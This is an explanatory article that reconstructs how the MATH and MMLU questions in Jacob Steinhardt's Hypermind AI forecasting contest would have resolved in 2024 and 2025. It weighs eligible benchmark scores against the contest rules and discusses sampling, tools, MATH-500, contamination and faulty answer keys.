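# How the MATH and MMLU questions in Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasting contest came out in 2024 and 2025

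## The contest, its rules and its first two results

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and members of Steinhardt's research group launched a contest to forecast progress in artificial intelligence. They asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems by the share each gets right. The two benchmarks Steinhardt singled out as most notable were MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Steinhardt published the outcomes for 2022 and 2023, but there is much less public information about the outcomes for 2024 and 2025.

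### The two benchmarks

Steinhardt's group, with Dan Hendrycks as lead author, published MATH in 2021. Its problems come from high-school competitions and have no answer options, so the solver has to produce a number or an expression. In an invented problem of this style, the solver must find k given that x² − 7x + k = 0 has two prime roots. The roots add up to 7, so they must be 2 and 5, and k is their product, 10. Only the final answer is graded, so a system that reasons correctly up to the last line and then writes 12 gets no credit.

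The MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The dataset has a training set, which developers may use to teach a model, and a test set for measuring it. The test set has 5,000 problems, 1,324 of them at level 5, according to *MATH Level 5*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI tracks scores on the hardest problems. When the contest opened, the best system solved 6.9% of the test set. Steinhardt expected most people to score below 50%, and at least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

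Hendrycks and others built MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) from four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. An invented example is "If a government sets a maximum rent well below the market rent, what is the most likely result? (A) a surplus of flats, (B) a shortage of flats, (C) no change in the flats on offer, (D) a rise in construction." The answer is B. Blind guessing scores about 25% on MMLU but close to nothing on MATH, so equal scores on the two benchmarks do not mean equal mastery.

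### Design and funding

The contest had six questions. Besides scores on MATH and MMLU, forecasters predicted scores on the video-recognition dataset Something Something v2, and the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, after an adversary had subtly altered the pictures. The other two questions concerned the computing power that different countries and organisations would use.

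Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Each of the six questions had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four dates, for a total of $30,000. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the prizes averaged roughly $80 per participant for each question, or $20 for each date. Steinhardt later wondered whether this was enough to make people try hard.

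Each forecaster submitted a probability distribution over possible scores, and Hypermind combined these into a single crowd distribution, whose midpoint is the crowd median. Hypermind paid forecasters according to the probability they had placed on the actual score. It used a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters maximise their expected payment by reporting the probabilities they believe.

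Hypermind capped the width of the distribution on some questions, so very unsure forecasters could not express their full uncertainty. Eli Lifland, who published a set of predictions for the contest, reached the cap on MMLU. Lifland estimated about a 40% chance that the 2022 MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's 90% interval without the cap. The cap made less difference on MATH, where Lifland had not used all the available width.

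Forecasters could also revise their forecasts between dates, so the contest has more than one crowd median for the same date. Hypermind accepted forecasts for June 2023 until 14 August 2022, by which time the first year's results were public. The first median for MATH in 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high in 2021.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, provided the money. Steinhardt said so in a forum comment and guessed that it had paid Hypermind directly. He was replying to a user who had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for his name and found nothing likely. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* describes a contract that would fit, for $147,180 in March 2021 to support forecasts on AI development. Steinhardt's name does not appear there, so the connection is an inference. The sum is nearly five times the prize money, so the contract, if it is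 the right one, paid for much besides prizes. A second contract, for $121,124, supported a tournament that Hypermind held with another platform, and looks like a separate project. In the same comment, Steinhardt said he thought the main effect of the funding had been the choice of Hypermind over a rival, Good Judgment, and that Hypermind's forecasters had turned out "not super good at AI questions" or had not tried hard enough.

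### What counted as a score

The rival forecasting site Metaculus opened its own copies of the MATH and MMLU questions in July 2022 and quoted Hypermind's rules in them. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* includes the MMLU rules ("SOTA" means state of the art, the highest score to date), and Steinhardt reprinted the MATH rules that same month. The two sets of rules have a similar structure but differ on training and on who decides doubtful cases.

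| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Highest score by an eligible model by 30 June of the year | The same |
| Training | Any method that does not use the test set | No training specifically on data from the MMLU dataset |
| Working before the answer | Model may use scratch space | No provision |
| Unreleased models | Eligible if a paper (on the preprint server arXiv or at a major machine-learning conference) or an official channel of an industry laboratory reports the score | The same |
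| Doubtful cases | Steinhardt's expert judgement | A leaderboard to which the question links |

The difference on training matters in practice because developers often fine-tune a model, i.e., train a finished model further on a narrower body of material. The MATH rule lets a laboratory fine-tune on the benchmark's own training problems, but not on the test set. The MMLU rule forbids training specifically on any part of the dataset. In 2022 the MMLU leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-3 at 43.9% with only a few worked examples in its prompt and at 53.9% after fine-tuning, so extra training of some kind could add ten points. The word "specifically" seems to allow a model whose training data happened to include MMLU questions among billions of web pages, though the rule does not specify how a judge would tell whether they were included by accident or on purpose.

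Unreleased models count only once somebody reports their scores, so the contest measured what laboratories had disclosed by each date, which could be well behind their best systems. One participant stayed out of the MMLU question for 2023 because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

On MATH, Steinhardt had the final say on doubtful cases while also publishing personal forecasts of the result. Steinhardt called this arrangement "a bit sketchy" but expected most outcomes to be clear. A doubtful case came up in August 2023 in the comments on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2023), the review of the contest's second year. A reader pointed to a new paper in which GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. A commenter who had helped collect the human scores for MATH argued that this result should not count, because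 the competitions behind the dataset forbid calculators and a script can try a thousand candidate answers instead of finding the idea a contestant would need. The same commenter had no objection to tools on MMLU, since many of the underlying exams permit calculators. Others replied that nothing in the Metaculus text excluded tools, and that a calculator running on the same hardware as the model is hard to separate from the model in principle.

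The wording favours allowing tools, because the rule restricts training data but does not restrict software. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast of the 2023 MATH score also suggests that Steinhardt, as judge, would have allowed them. It listed giving a model a calculator as a possible source of improvement, which would have been odd if the rule disqualified that method. Steinhardt put the chance that somebody would try this at about 50%, provided that an industry laboratory published a paper focused on mathematics that year. Steinhardt never had to decide whether tools were allowed for 2022 or 2023, because neither of the winning MATH systems relied on a calculator or similar tool.

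### The outcomes of 2022 and 2023

The first result on MATH was 50.3%, against a crowd median of 12.7%. It came from Minerva, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which Google had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Google published the score on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt was told was a coincidence. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. The size of the first year's miss therefore depended partly on when Google published, but forecasters had still put very little probability on a result like Minerva's.

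Minerva's score depended on majority voting, in which the system samples many solutions to the same problem and submits the most common final answer. This added almost 17 points, because correct solutions tend to agree on an answer more often than wrong ones do. Steinhardt accepted the resulting 50.3%, which established that the MATH rule allows majority voting and does not limit a system to one attempt per problem.

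The MMLU question for 2022 resolved at 67.5%, compared with the crowd's median forecast of 57.1%. The score came from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google's sister company DeepMind, with a few worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Steinhardt noticed that combining Chinchilla with Minerva would in theory give a higher score. Minerva reached 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, where Chinchilla reached 54.9%. Using Minerva's results for those 19 of the 57 subjects would raise the overall score by (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, to 74.2%. Nobody had reported such a combined system, however, so the outcome stayed at 67.5%.

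A year later the MATH result was 69.6%. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, then the company's leading model. They trained the model on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They also had it solve problems from the MATH training set, kept the solutions that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on these so that it would write one reasoning step per line. This last step was meant only to fix the format, but Steinhardt guessed that it accounted for about 8 points of the gain over Minerva. The contest's rules allowed this procedure for MATH but would have disqualified a model that had done the equivalent on MMLU.

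The same paper also reported a higher score. Lightman and colleagues had trained a second model to grade solutions and pick the best, instead of using majority voting. This raised the score by about 10 points, by Steinhardt's rounding. Steinhardt rejected the higher score because the training had used data that the rule did not allow. This is the contest's most useful precedent for the later dates, since it shows that Steinhardt checked how a laboratory had produced a score and would accept a lower one from the same paper if the higher one broke the rule.

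The 2023 result for MMLU was 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. OpenAI published this score in March 2023, so it counted toward the 2023 resolution, and the 2024 result could be higher only if someone reported a better score in the following twelve months. Steinhardt knew of several prompting methods that would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but no one had formally documented them for MMLU, and they did not affect the outcome.

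By July 2022, after Minerva came out, the crowd's median MATH forecast for June 2023 had risen from 21% in the original contest to 64.1%, closer to the actual result. Its median MMLU forecast that July was 72.5%, and the actual result fell far outside the crowd's distribution for the second year in a row.

### The Metaculus copies and the missing settlements

Metaculus is a public site where anyone can post probabilities. Its copies of the two questions opened on 4 July 2022, a few days after the first deadline, and cover the three remaining dates. Both say they "should resolve identically to the Hypermind forecasts", so official outcomes might also appear there. For 2023, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives a result of 69.6%, the same as Steinhardt's. The figures of 91.1% for 2024 and 96.8% for 2025 on Metaculus are median user forecasts recorded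 while those dates were still open, not results.

Both copies closed to forecasts on 29 June 2025 and were due to resolve the next day. In October 2025, the MATH question still had a notice on Metaculus saying it was waiting to be resolved. In November 2025, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), with forecasts from 47 people, had the same notice. The notice applies to each group of dates as a whole, so a separate entry for 2024 could exist, but none has been found.

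Searches find no third review by Steinhardt, who ended the 2023 review by looking forward to the next round of results in a year's time. Steinhardt's posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name jsteinhardt, include the reviews of July 2022 and August 2023 but nothing on the contest's later dates. As of March 2026, the newest post there was a year old and on another subject. Steinhardt had copied both earlier reviews to the forum from a personal blog, so a third would probably have appeared there too, although Steinhardt could have posted it only on the blog. Searches also find no results page or payout notice from Hypermind. Hypermind presumably had to fix a value for each date to divide the prize money, but any such values do not seem to be public.

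Barnett (2021) put a similar question to Metaculus users in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, with a deadline of 1 January 2025, and Metaculus resolved it at 94.8%. The deadline differs from Hypermind's, and the commenter who wanted to exclude calculators said that a note from early 2022 had excluded them from the Metaculus question. The result can still serve as a rough check. Because a record can only rise, the MATH outcome under identical rules would be at most 94.8% for June 2024 and at least 94.8% for June 2025.

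Steinhardt, Hypermind and Metaculus have not published official values for the 2024 and 2025 questions, so the outcomes have to be reconstructed by applying the written rules and Steinhardt's two years of precedent to the scores that laboratories had reported by each date.

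## MATH in June 2024 and June 2025: which scores qualified

The best eligible score on MATH was probably 91.1% on 30 June 2024, from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics, and 98.8% on 30 June 2025, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both values are reconstructed. A strict judge could have chosen a score as low as 80.6% for 2024. The 2025 score is uncertain mainly because developers had stopped testing their best models on the full MATH test set and used a sample of 500 problems instead.

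### The candidates for June 2024

Google gave two scores for the specialised Gemini model in its May 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5. The model solved 80.6% of the problems when it answered each one once, and 91.1% when it wrote 256 solutions to each problem and Google's system selected one. It used no code, web search or theorem-proving software. Google had not released the model, but the contest's rules allow unreleased models.

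The general-purpose models of the time were well behind. OpenAI reported 76.6% for GPT-4o in May 2024. Anthropic reported 60.1% for Claude 3 Opus in March and 71.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten days before the deadline. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an outside test that ranked the three in the same order. On 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level, GPT-4o solved 67.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.5% and Claude 3 Opus 41.9%.

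The only other serious candidate is GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, which scored 84.3% in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper came out in August 2023, a few weeks too late for the 2023 question.

| System | Date | Score | Method | Eligible? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | August 2023 | 84.3% | Code, plus a weighted vote over 16 solutions | Probably | The rule does not mention tools |
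| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 60.1% | One answer | Yes | Official report, no known breach |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.7% | Majority vote over 32 solutions | Yes | Same method as the 2022 winner |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 76.6% | One answer | Yes | Official report, no known breach |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematics version | May 2024 | 80.6% | One answer | Yes | Unreleased models count |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematics version | May 2024 | 91.1% | One solution selected from 256 | Probably | The rule limits training data, not selection |
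| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 71.1% | One answer | Yes | Official report, no known breach |

### Sampling many answers

Gemini's two scores differ by ten points, so the 2024 outcome depends mostly on whether a system may write many solutions and pick one. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% relied on majority voting, and Steinhardt accepted it. Google used a slightly different method for Gemini, which its report labels "rm@256". The "rm" most likely stands for reward model, a second model that developers train to grade solutions.

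A reward model can select a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. Suppose that 100 of the 256 solutions to a problem end in 12, which is wrong, and 30 end in 10, which is right. A majority vote submits 12, but a good reward model may still give one of the 30 the highest score. Both methods submit a single answer without using the answer key, so scoring that answer is a much stricter measure than counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct.

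The MATH rule does not exclude a grader. Steinhardt also seems to have expected one, since the July 2022 forecast of the next year's score listed improvements on majority voting as a possible source of gains, worth perhaps 8 points and at most 25. The 91.1% should therefore qualify, provided that Google did not train its grader on test problems. Google did not publish the grader's training data, so outsiders cannot check this.

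Metaculus forecasters may have read the rule the same way. Their median for June 2024 was exactly 91.1%, though the match could be a coincidence. The middle half of their distribution ran from 88.5% to 92.9%.

### Code tools

Zhou and colleagues reached 84.3% by combining code with sampling, and most of the final gain came from sampling. GPT-4 Code Interpreter scored 69.7% when it could write and run programs freely. Asking it to check each answer with further code, and to try again if the check failed, raised the score to 73.5%. The researchers then sampled 16 solutions per problem and held a vote that gave more weight to solutions that had passed the check, which added almost 11 points. Running code also helped, as the model scored 6.9 points higher when allowed a single program than when allowed none.

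The commenter who wanted to bar calculators from the MATH question had a good point about what the benchmark measures. Suppose a problem asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by the sum of their digits. A contestant has to find some structure in the problem, while a program can try all 900 numbers. The people whose scores the commenter had helped to collect worked without calculators, so a model with a programming tool is taking a different test. Huang and colleagues banned code from their experiments after finding that a brute-force search made many of the problems trivial.

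One reader replied that a benchmark should count whatever symbolic tools a model will have in practice. Some found the line between model and tool arbitrary, but the commenter answered that exams draw it all the time, since a "no calculators" rule does not ban mental arithmetic.

The commenter was probably right about which test would be better, but the 84.3% looks eligible under the rule as written. The dispute doesn't affect the June 2024 result as long as Gemini's 91.1% counts, because Gemini used no tools. It would matter only to a judge who rejected selection by a reward model but accepted code and weighted voting. That judge would have settled on 84.3% or more, since other teams may have scored higher with the same combination by the deadline.

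### The candidates for June 2025

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, too late for the June 2024 date. The company had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model write out long reasoning before it answers. The MATH rule explicitly allows such scratch work. The model's first reported score was 94.8%, and in December OpenAI published a score of 96.4% for a newer version.

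The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which scored 97.3%. In April, OpenAI added scores for o3 (98.1%) and o4-mini (98.2%), both at their highest reasoning settings, to the public code repository where it keeps its test results.

Google left MATH out of the results it published when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's 98.8% comes from another developer, MiniMax, which listed it for comparison in a June 2025 paper on its own model, M1. The rule requires that a paper report the performance but doesn't specify whose paper, so on a literal reading the 98.8% counts. A judge who insisted on the developer's own figures would have chosen o4-mini's 98.2%.

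| System | Date | Score | Method | Eligible? | Where the score appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | 94.8% | One answer, MATH-500 | If MATH-500 counts | OpenAI's announcement |
| o1, newer version | December 2024 | 96.4% | One answer, MATH-500 | If MATH-500 counts | OpenAI's announcement |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3% | One answer, MATH-500 | If MATH-500 counts | DeepSeek's paper |
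| o3 | April 2025 | 98.1% | One answer, MATH-500 | If MATH-500 counts | OpenAI's code repository |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 98.2% | One answer, MATH-500 | If MATH-500 counts | OpenAI's code repository |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 98.8% | One answer, MATH-500 | If MATH-500 counts | MiniMax's paper on M1 |

None of these scores needed voting or a grader, so within a year the argument over sampling no longer mattered. The argument was now about MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

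### Training on test problems, and where MATH-500 came from

MATH-500 is a by-product of the same paper where Steinhardt got the disputed scores of 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a reward model that grades each step of a solution. They paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

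MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the project grew, the labellers were marking several solutions to the same problem, and the researchers worried that the grader would fit those problems too closely. They moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, picked uniformly at random, for the evaluation. Other developers later adopted these 500 problems as a separate test.

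The grader reached 78.2% by choosing the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, but Steinhardt rejected that score in favour of the 69.6% from majority voting. The rule bars any use of the test set, and the researchers had trained the grader on 4,500 test problems, though not on the 500 used for evaluation. This gave it 60% more training problems than the official split allows.

This precedent is hard to apply to 2025. A laboratory could train on the other 4,500 test problems and still get a valid score on MATH-500, but it would break the contest's rule. Lightman and colleagues released their data for anyone to use, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have not published full lists of the problems they used to train their reasoning models. In 2023 Steinhardt could see the breach only because the researchers had described it. For 2025 a judge would have had to ask the laboratories or trust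 them, and would probably have trusted them.

### Whether a MATH-500 score can settle a question about MATH

The contest had in effect already accepted a MATH-500 score. The official outcome for 2023, 69.6%, came from Lightman and colleagues, who evaluated all their methods on those 500 problems. Steinhardt does not mention this in his review. He may have considered the sample good enough, or he may not have noticed.

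The sample is statistically good enough for most purposes. Its mix of subjects and difficulty levels closely follows the full test set, although people sometimes describe it as a selection of the hardest problems. A score of 98% means 490 correct answers out of 500. The standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 500), or about 0.6 percentage points. A 95% interval that accounts for the score being close to 100% runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%.

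A model with 98% on MATH-500 would almost certainly have scored above 96% on all 5,000 problems, given the same training. The sample is much less reliable for determining which model is best. The gap between o4-mini's 98.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98.8% is three problems, and a different random 500 might have reversed it. The highest of several nearly equal scores also tends to be inflated by luck. The evidence is therefore not precise enough to support 98.8% as the answer to a forecasting question that pays according to the exact value.

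If a judge had insisted on the full test set, the outcome would have been at least 91.8%, the MATH score Google reported for Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025. The best models could clearly have scored higher, but few developers still ran the longer test. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark records, lists MATH and MATH-500 separately. Its record for the full set is 95.1%, by a Qwen model that came out after the contest's last deadline. That is lower than the 97.3% it lists for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500.

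Barnett's separate Metaculus question, which had a deadline of 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8%, the score OpenAI had announced for o1 in September. Whoever resolved it seems to have treated a MATH-500 score as a MATH score and passed over the 96.4% that OpenAI published two weeks before the deadline. The users' final median was 95.05%, with the middle half of the distribution between 92.9% and 97.1%. The result falls between 91.1% and 98.8%, as it should, but it can't be used to choose between Gemini's 80.6% and 91.1% because both are below it.

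### Contamination

MATH has been on the internet since 2021, often with its solutions, and developers train their models on much of the internet. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had seen MATH-500. They gave a model the first 60% of a problem's text and recorded how often it produced the rest word for word, and how often it reached the right answer without being given the rest.

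Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one case, a related Qwen model was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about which roots of 2²⁴ are whole numbers, and gave the correct answer, 7.

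The researchers also ran the test on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was newer than the models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of those problems and answered 2% of them. Its MATH-500 result is therefore hard to explain by a general ability to guess how math problems continue.

These are small models, and neither ever held the MATH record. But the experiment shows that the test problems got into one major developer's training data, which makes it plausible that they got into others'. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and solves a share a of the remaining problems, its score is m + (1 − m)a. With m at one half, the scale of leakage found in Qwen, a score of 98% means that a is 96%, so leakage would have added 2 points. For Gemini's 91.1%, a is about 82%, so leakage would have added about 9 points. This calculation assumes that the memorised problems are as hard as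 the others. There is no comparable evidence of leakage for either Gemini model.

Huang and colleagues instead changed the problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each of the 279 level-5 problems. The simple variant has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard variant looks almost the same as the original problem, but the original method no longer solves it. A model that had only memorised answers would fail on both.

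| Model | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The three reasoning models lost almost nothing on the simple variants, so memorised answers can't explain much of their scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 or 6 points, which may partly reflect memorisation. The reasoning models' results are reassuring about the 2025 candidates, since o1-mini and o1-preview are closely related to o1, but the researchers did not test o3, o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

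The drop of about 15 points on the hard variants is more difficult to interpret, because those problems are harder than the originals. Part of the drop comes from models applying a familiar method where it no longer fits. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in order, and the second speaker must sit next to both of the others. Only a third of the possible orders satisfy this, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the old answer of 1/12 in some of its attempts. The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to this kind of memorisation. This is a real weakness, but the contest asked about the score on MATH, and learning the standard methods of competition mathematics is a legitimate way to earn that score.

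Whether leaked problems disqualify a model depends on how literally one reads the ban on using the test set. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues removed MATH problems from their mathematical training text by searching for matching strings, but warned that reworded copies could remain and that GPT-4's original training data had probably included some test problems. Steinhardt still accepted their 69.6%, and rejected only the score from the grader they had deliberately trained on test problems. By that precedent, accidental leakage does not disqualify the 2024 and 2025 candidates. A stricter reading would also have excluded the official 2023 result.

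## MMLU in June 2024 and June 2025: which scores qualified

As of 30 June 2024, the best eligible MMLU score was probably 91.7%, from Gemini 1.5 Pro with majority voting. As of 30 June 2025, it was probably 93.3%, from OpenAI's o3. Both values are reconstructed. A stricter judge could have chosen 90.4% or even 88.7% for 2024, and 92.3% for 2025.

Metaculus shows only one settled value for its copy of the question, 86.4%. The value is undated, but it must be the 2023 outcome, because it equals GPT-4's score from March 2023 and Google had reported a higher score by December of that year.

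### The candidates for June 2024

Six systems approached or broke the record in the twelve months before the deadline. Most have at least two published scores because developers tried more than one way of asking the questions.

| System | Date of highest score | Lower score | Highest score | Method behind the highest score | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 32 answers per question, with a fallback | Probably: Google tuned one setting on MMLU questions |
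| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 86.4% | 90.1% | Microsoft's Medprompt+ prompting | Probably: prompting is not training |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 86.8% | 88.2% | Five examples, reasoning before the answer | Yes: official report, no known breach |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 87.2% | 88.7% | No examples, reasoning before the answer | Yes: official report, no known breach |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 85.9% | 91.7% | Majority vote | Probably: the rule does not limit attempts |
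| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 88.3% | 90.4% | Five examples, reasoning before the answer | Yes: official report, no known breach |

The MMLU rule restricts training but not voting or working before the answer. Steinhardt accepted majority voting on MATH and used a voted score in the July 2022 estimate that combined Chinchilla with Minerva. That score was Minerva's 75.0% on the science subjects, which would have been 63.9% without voting. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 91.7% should therefore count. A judge who allowed only one answer per question would have used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90.4%. One who also required the traditional format, with five examples and an immediate answer, would have used the same model's 88.7%.

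### How much the prompt matters

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks fifth of six by lower score and first by highest score. Its two scores are 5.8 points apart, while the six highest scores are within 3.5 points of each other.

Google's method for Gemini Ultra shows where such gains come from. The model wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed on an option, Google submitted that option. Otherwise it submitted the answer the model gave without reasoning. Taking the most common answer from the 32 chains without this fallback added only about one point.

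Google chose the level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions, which are part of the dataset but separate from the test. This comes closer to breaking the rule than anything else in the table, but adjusting one threshold outside the model hardly counts as training the model on the dataset.

Which company's model ranked higher also depended on the prompting method. With five examples and no reasoning, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. When Google applied its 32-sample method to both, Gemini scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3%. Google advertised Gemini's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, with a note that the prompting techniques differed.

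Microsoft researchers replied within days. Their method, Medprompt, finds solved questions similar to the one being asked and adds them to the prompt, with reasoning written by GPT-4. It then asks the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. This scored 89.1% with five repetitions and 89.6% with 20. Combining it with a simpler prompt raised the score to 90.10%, against Gemini's 90.04%, a lead of about eight questions on a test of 14,042.

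Few users would pay to sample 32 answers per question, which comes to almost 450,000 answers for all of MMLU. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside test of Gemini models, avoided sampling many answers per question because of the cost.

Smaller changes in how the test is run can also affect the score. OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7%, but its code repository, *simple-evals*, lists the same May 2024 model at 87.2%. The repository's run used the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and the announcement probably used a different one. The 1.5-point difference is as large as the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.3%) on the simplest comparison.

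Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers often produced their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways. They set up a leaderboard at Stanford that tests every model with the same simple prompts. That is a better way to compare models, but the contest counted the highest score anyone had reported, which favored scores that developers had worked hardest to raise.

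### The candidates for June 2025

Reasoning models took over the record, as they had on MATH, but the gains were much smaller.

| System | Date | Score | Eligible? | Where the score appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | 92.3% | Yes | OpenAI's announcement |
| o1, newer version | December 2024 | 91.8% | Yes | OpenAI's code repository |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 90.8% | Yes | DeepSeek's paper |
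| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 90.8% | Yes | OpenAI's code repository |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90.2% | Yes | OpenAI's announcement |
| o3, highest reasoning setting | April 2025 | 93.3% | Probably | OpenAI's code repository |

The only doubt about o3 is whether a code repository is an "official communication channel". OpenAI describes the repository as a way to be transparent about the accuracy figures it publishes with its models, so it should qualify. A judge who disagreed would have used o1's 92.3% instead. Searches found no higher eligible score from another laboratory. *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab...* (2024), a Metaculus forecasting question about which company's public model would lead on MMLU at the start of 2025, offers a rough check. Metaculus resolved it to OpenAI, which fits o1's position in the table.

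These scores have less sampling error than the MATH-500 scores because MMLU has 28 times as many questions. The standard error of o3's score is √(0.933 × 0.067 / 14,042), or about 0.2 points. The one-point gap between o3 and o1 equals about 140 questions.

Longer reasoning helped little on MMLU, where o3 scored 92.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 93.3% at its highest. The smaller o3-mini reached 97.9% on MATH-500 at its highest setting but only 86.9% on MMLU, slightly below GPT-4o. Unlike competition problems, MMLU includes questions about facts, such as those about viruses, that a small model can't work out if it never learned them.

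Google might have beaten o3 if it had used majority voting again, but *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports single attempts without voting unless otherwise stated. The 2025 value therefore reflects less effort to raise the score than the 2024 value does.

### A leaderboard that nobody updates

Under the MMLU rule, a leaderboard settles doubtful cases. This is almost certainly the table in the code repository for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark. To get a model listed, developers had to contact the researchers or submit a change to the repository. The repository last changed on 28 May 2023, and a copy from April 2025 still lists Chinchilla first, at 67.5%.

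GPT-4's score of 86.4% came out more than two months before that last change, but nobody added it to the leaderboard. Steinhardt still settled the 2023 question at 86.4%, so a clear score did not have to be on the leaderboard to count. But if a judge was unsure about Gemini's 91.7% and looked for it there, its absence would count against it. The same would be true of every other model since 2022, so the judge would have to fall back on the best score that raised no doubts, probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90.4%. Using the leaderboard's top score as the answer would give an absurd 67.5% for both years.

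Even an up-to-date table would have been little help in deciding which scores qualified. The table includes a fine-tuned GPT-3 alongside models that had seen only a few examples, so its maintainers were not checking entries against the contest's rule.

The obvious substitute was Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark records and was still running on both deadlines. Meta closed it on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a page by Codesota, a would-be successor. The old address now leads to a list of popular papers, though Coursera notes that the data remain public. A new site under the same name opened in May 2026. Its founder, Niels, describes in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) adding results gradually, starting with models supported in a widely used open-source library, which makes the site a poor place to look up o3 or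 Gemini.

### Faulty answer keys

Some MMLU questions have no right answer, or have the wrong answer marked as correct in the key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether that option matched the key. The 5,700 questions they checked make up MMLU-Redux.

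More than 9% of these questions had an error. Because the subjects differ in size, the researchers weighted the results and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Virology was the worst subject. There, 57% of the questions checked had errors, and roughly a third had the wrong answer in the key. Other faults came from careless copying. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it, and a formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, though they mean the same thing.

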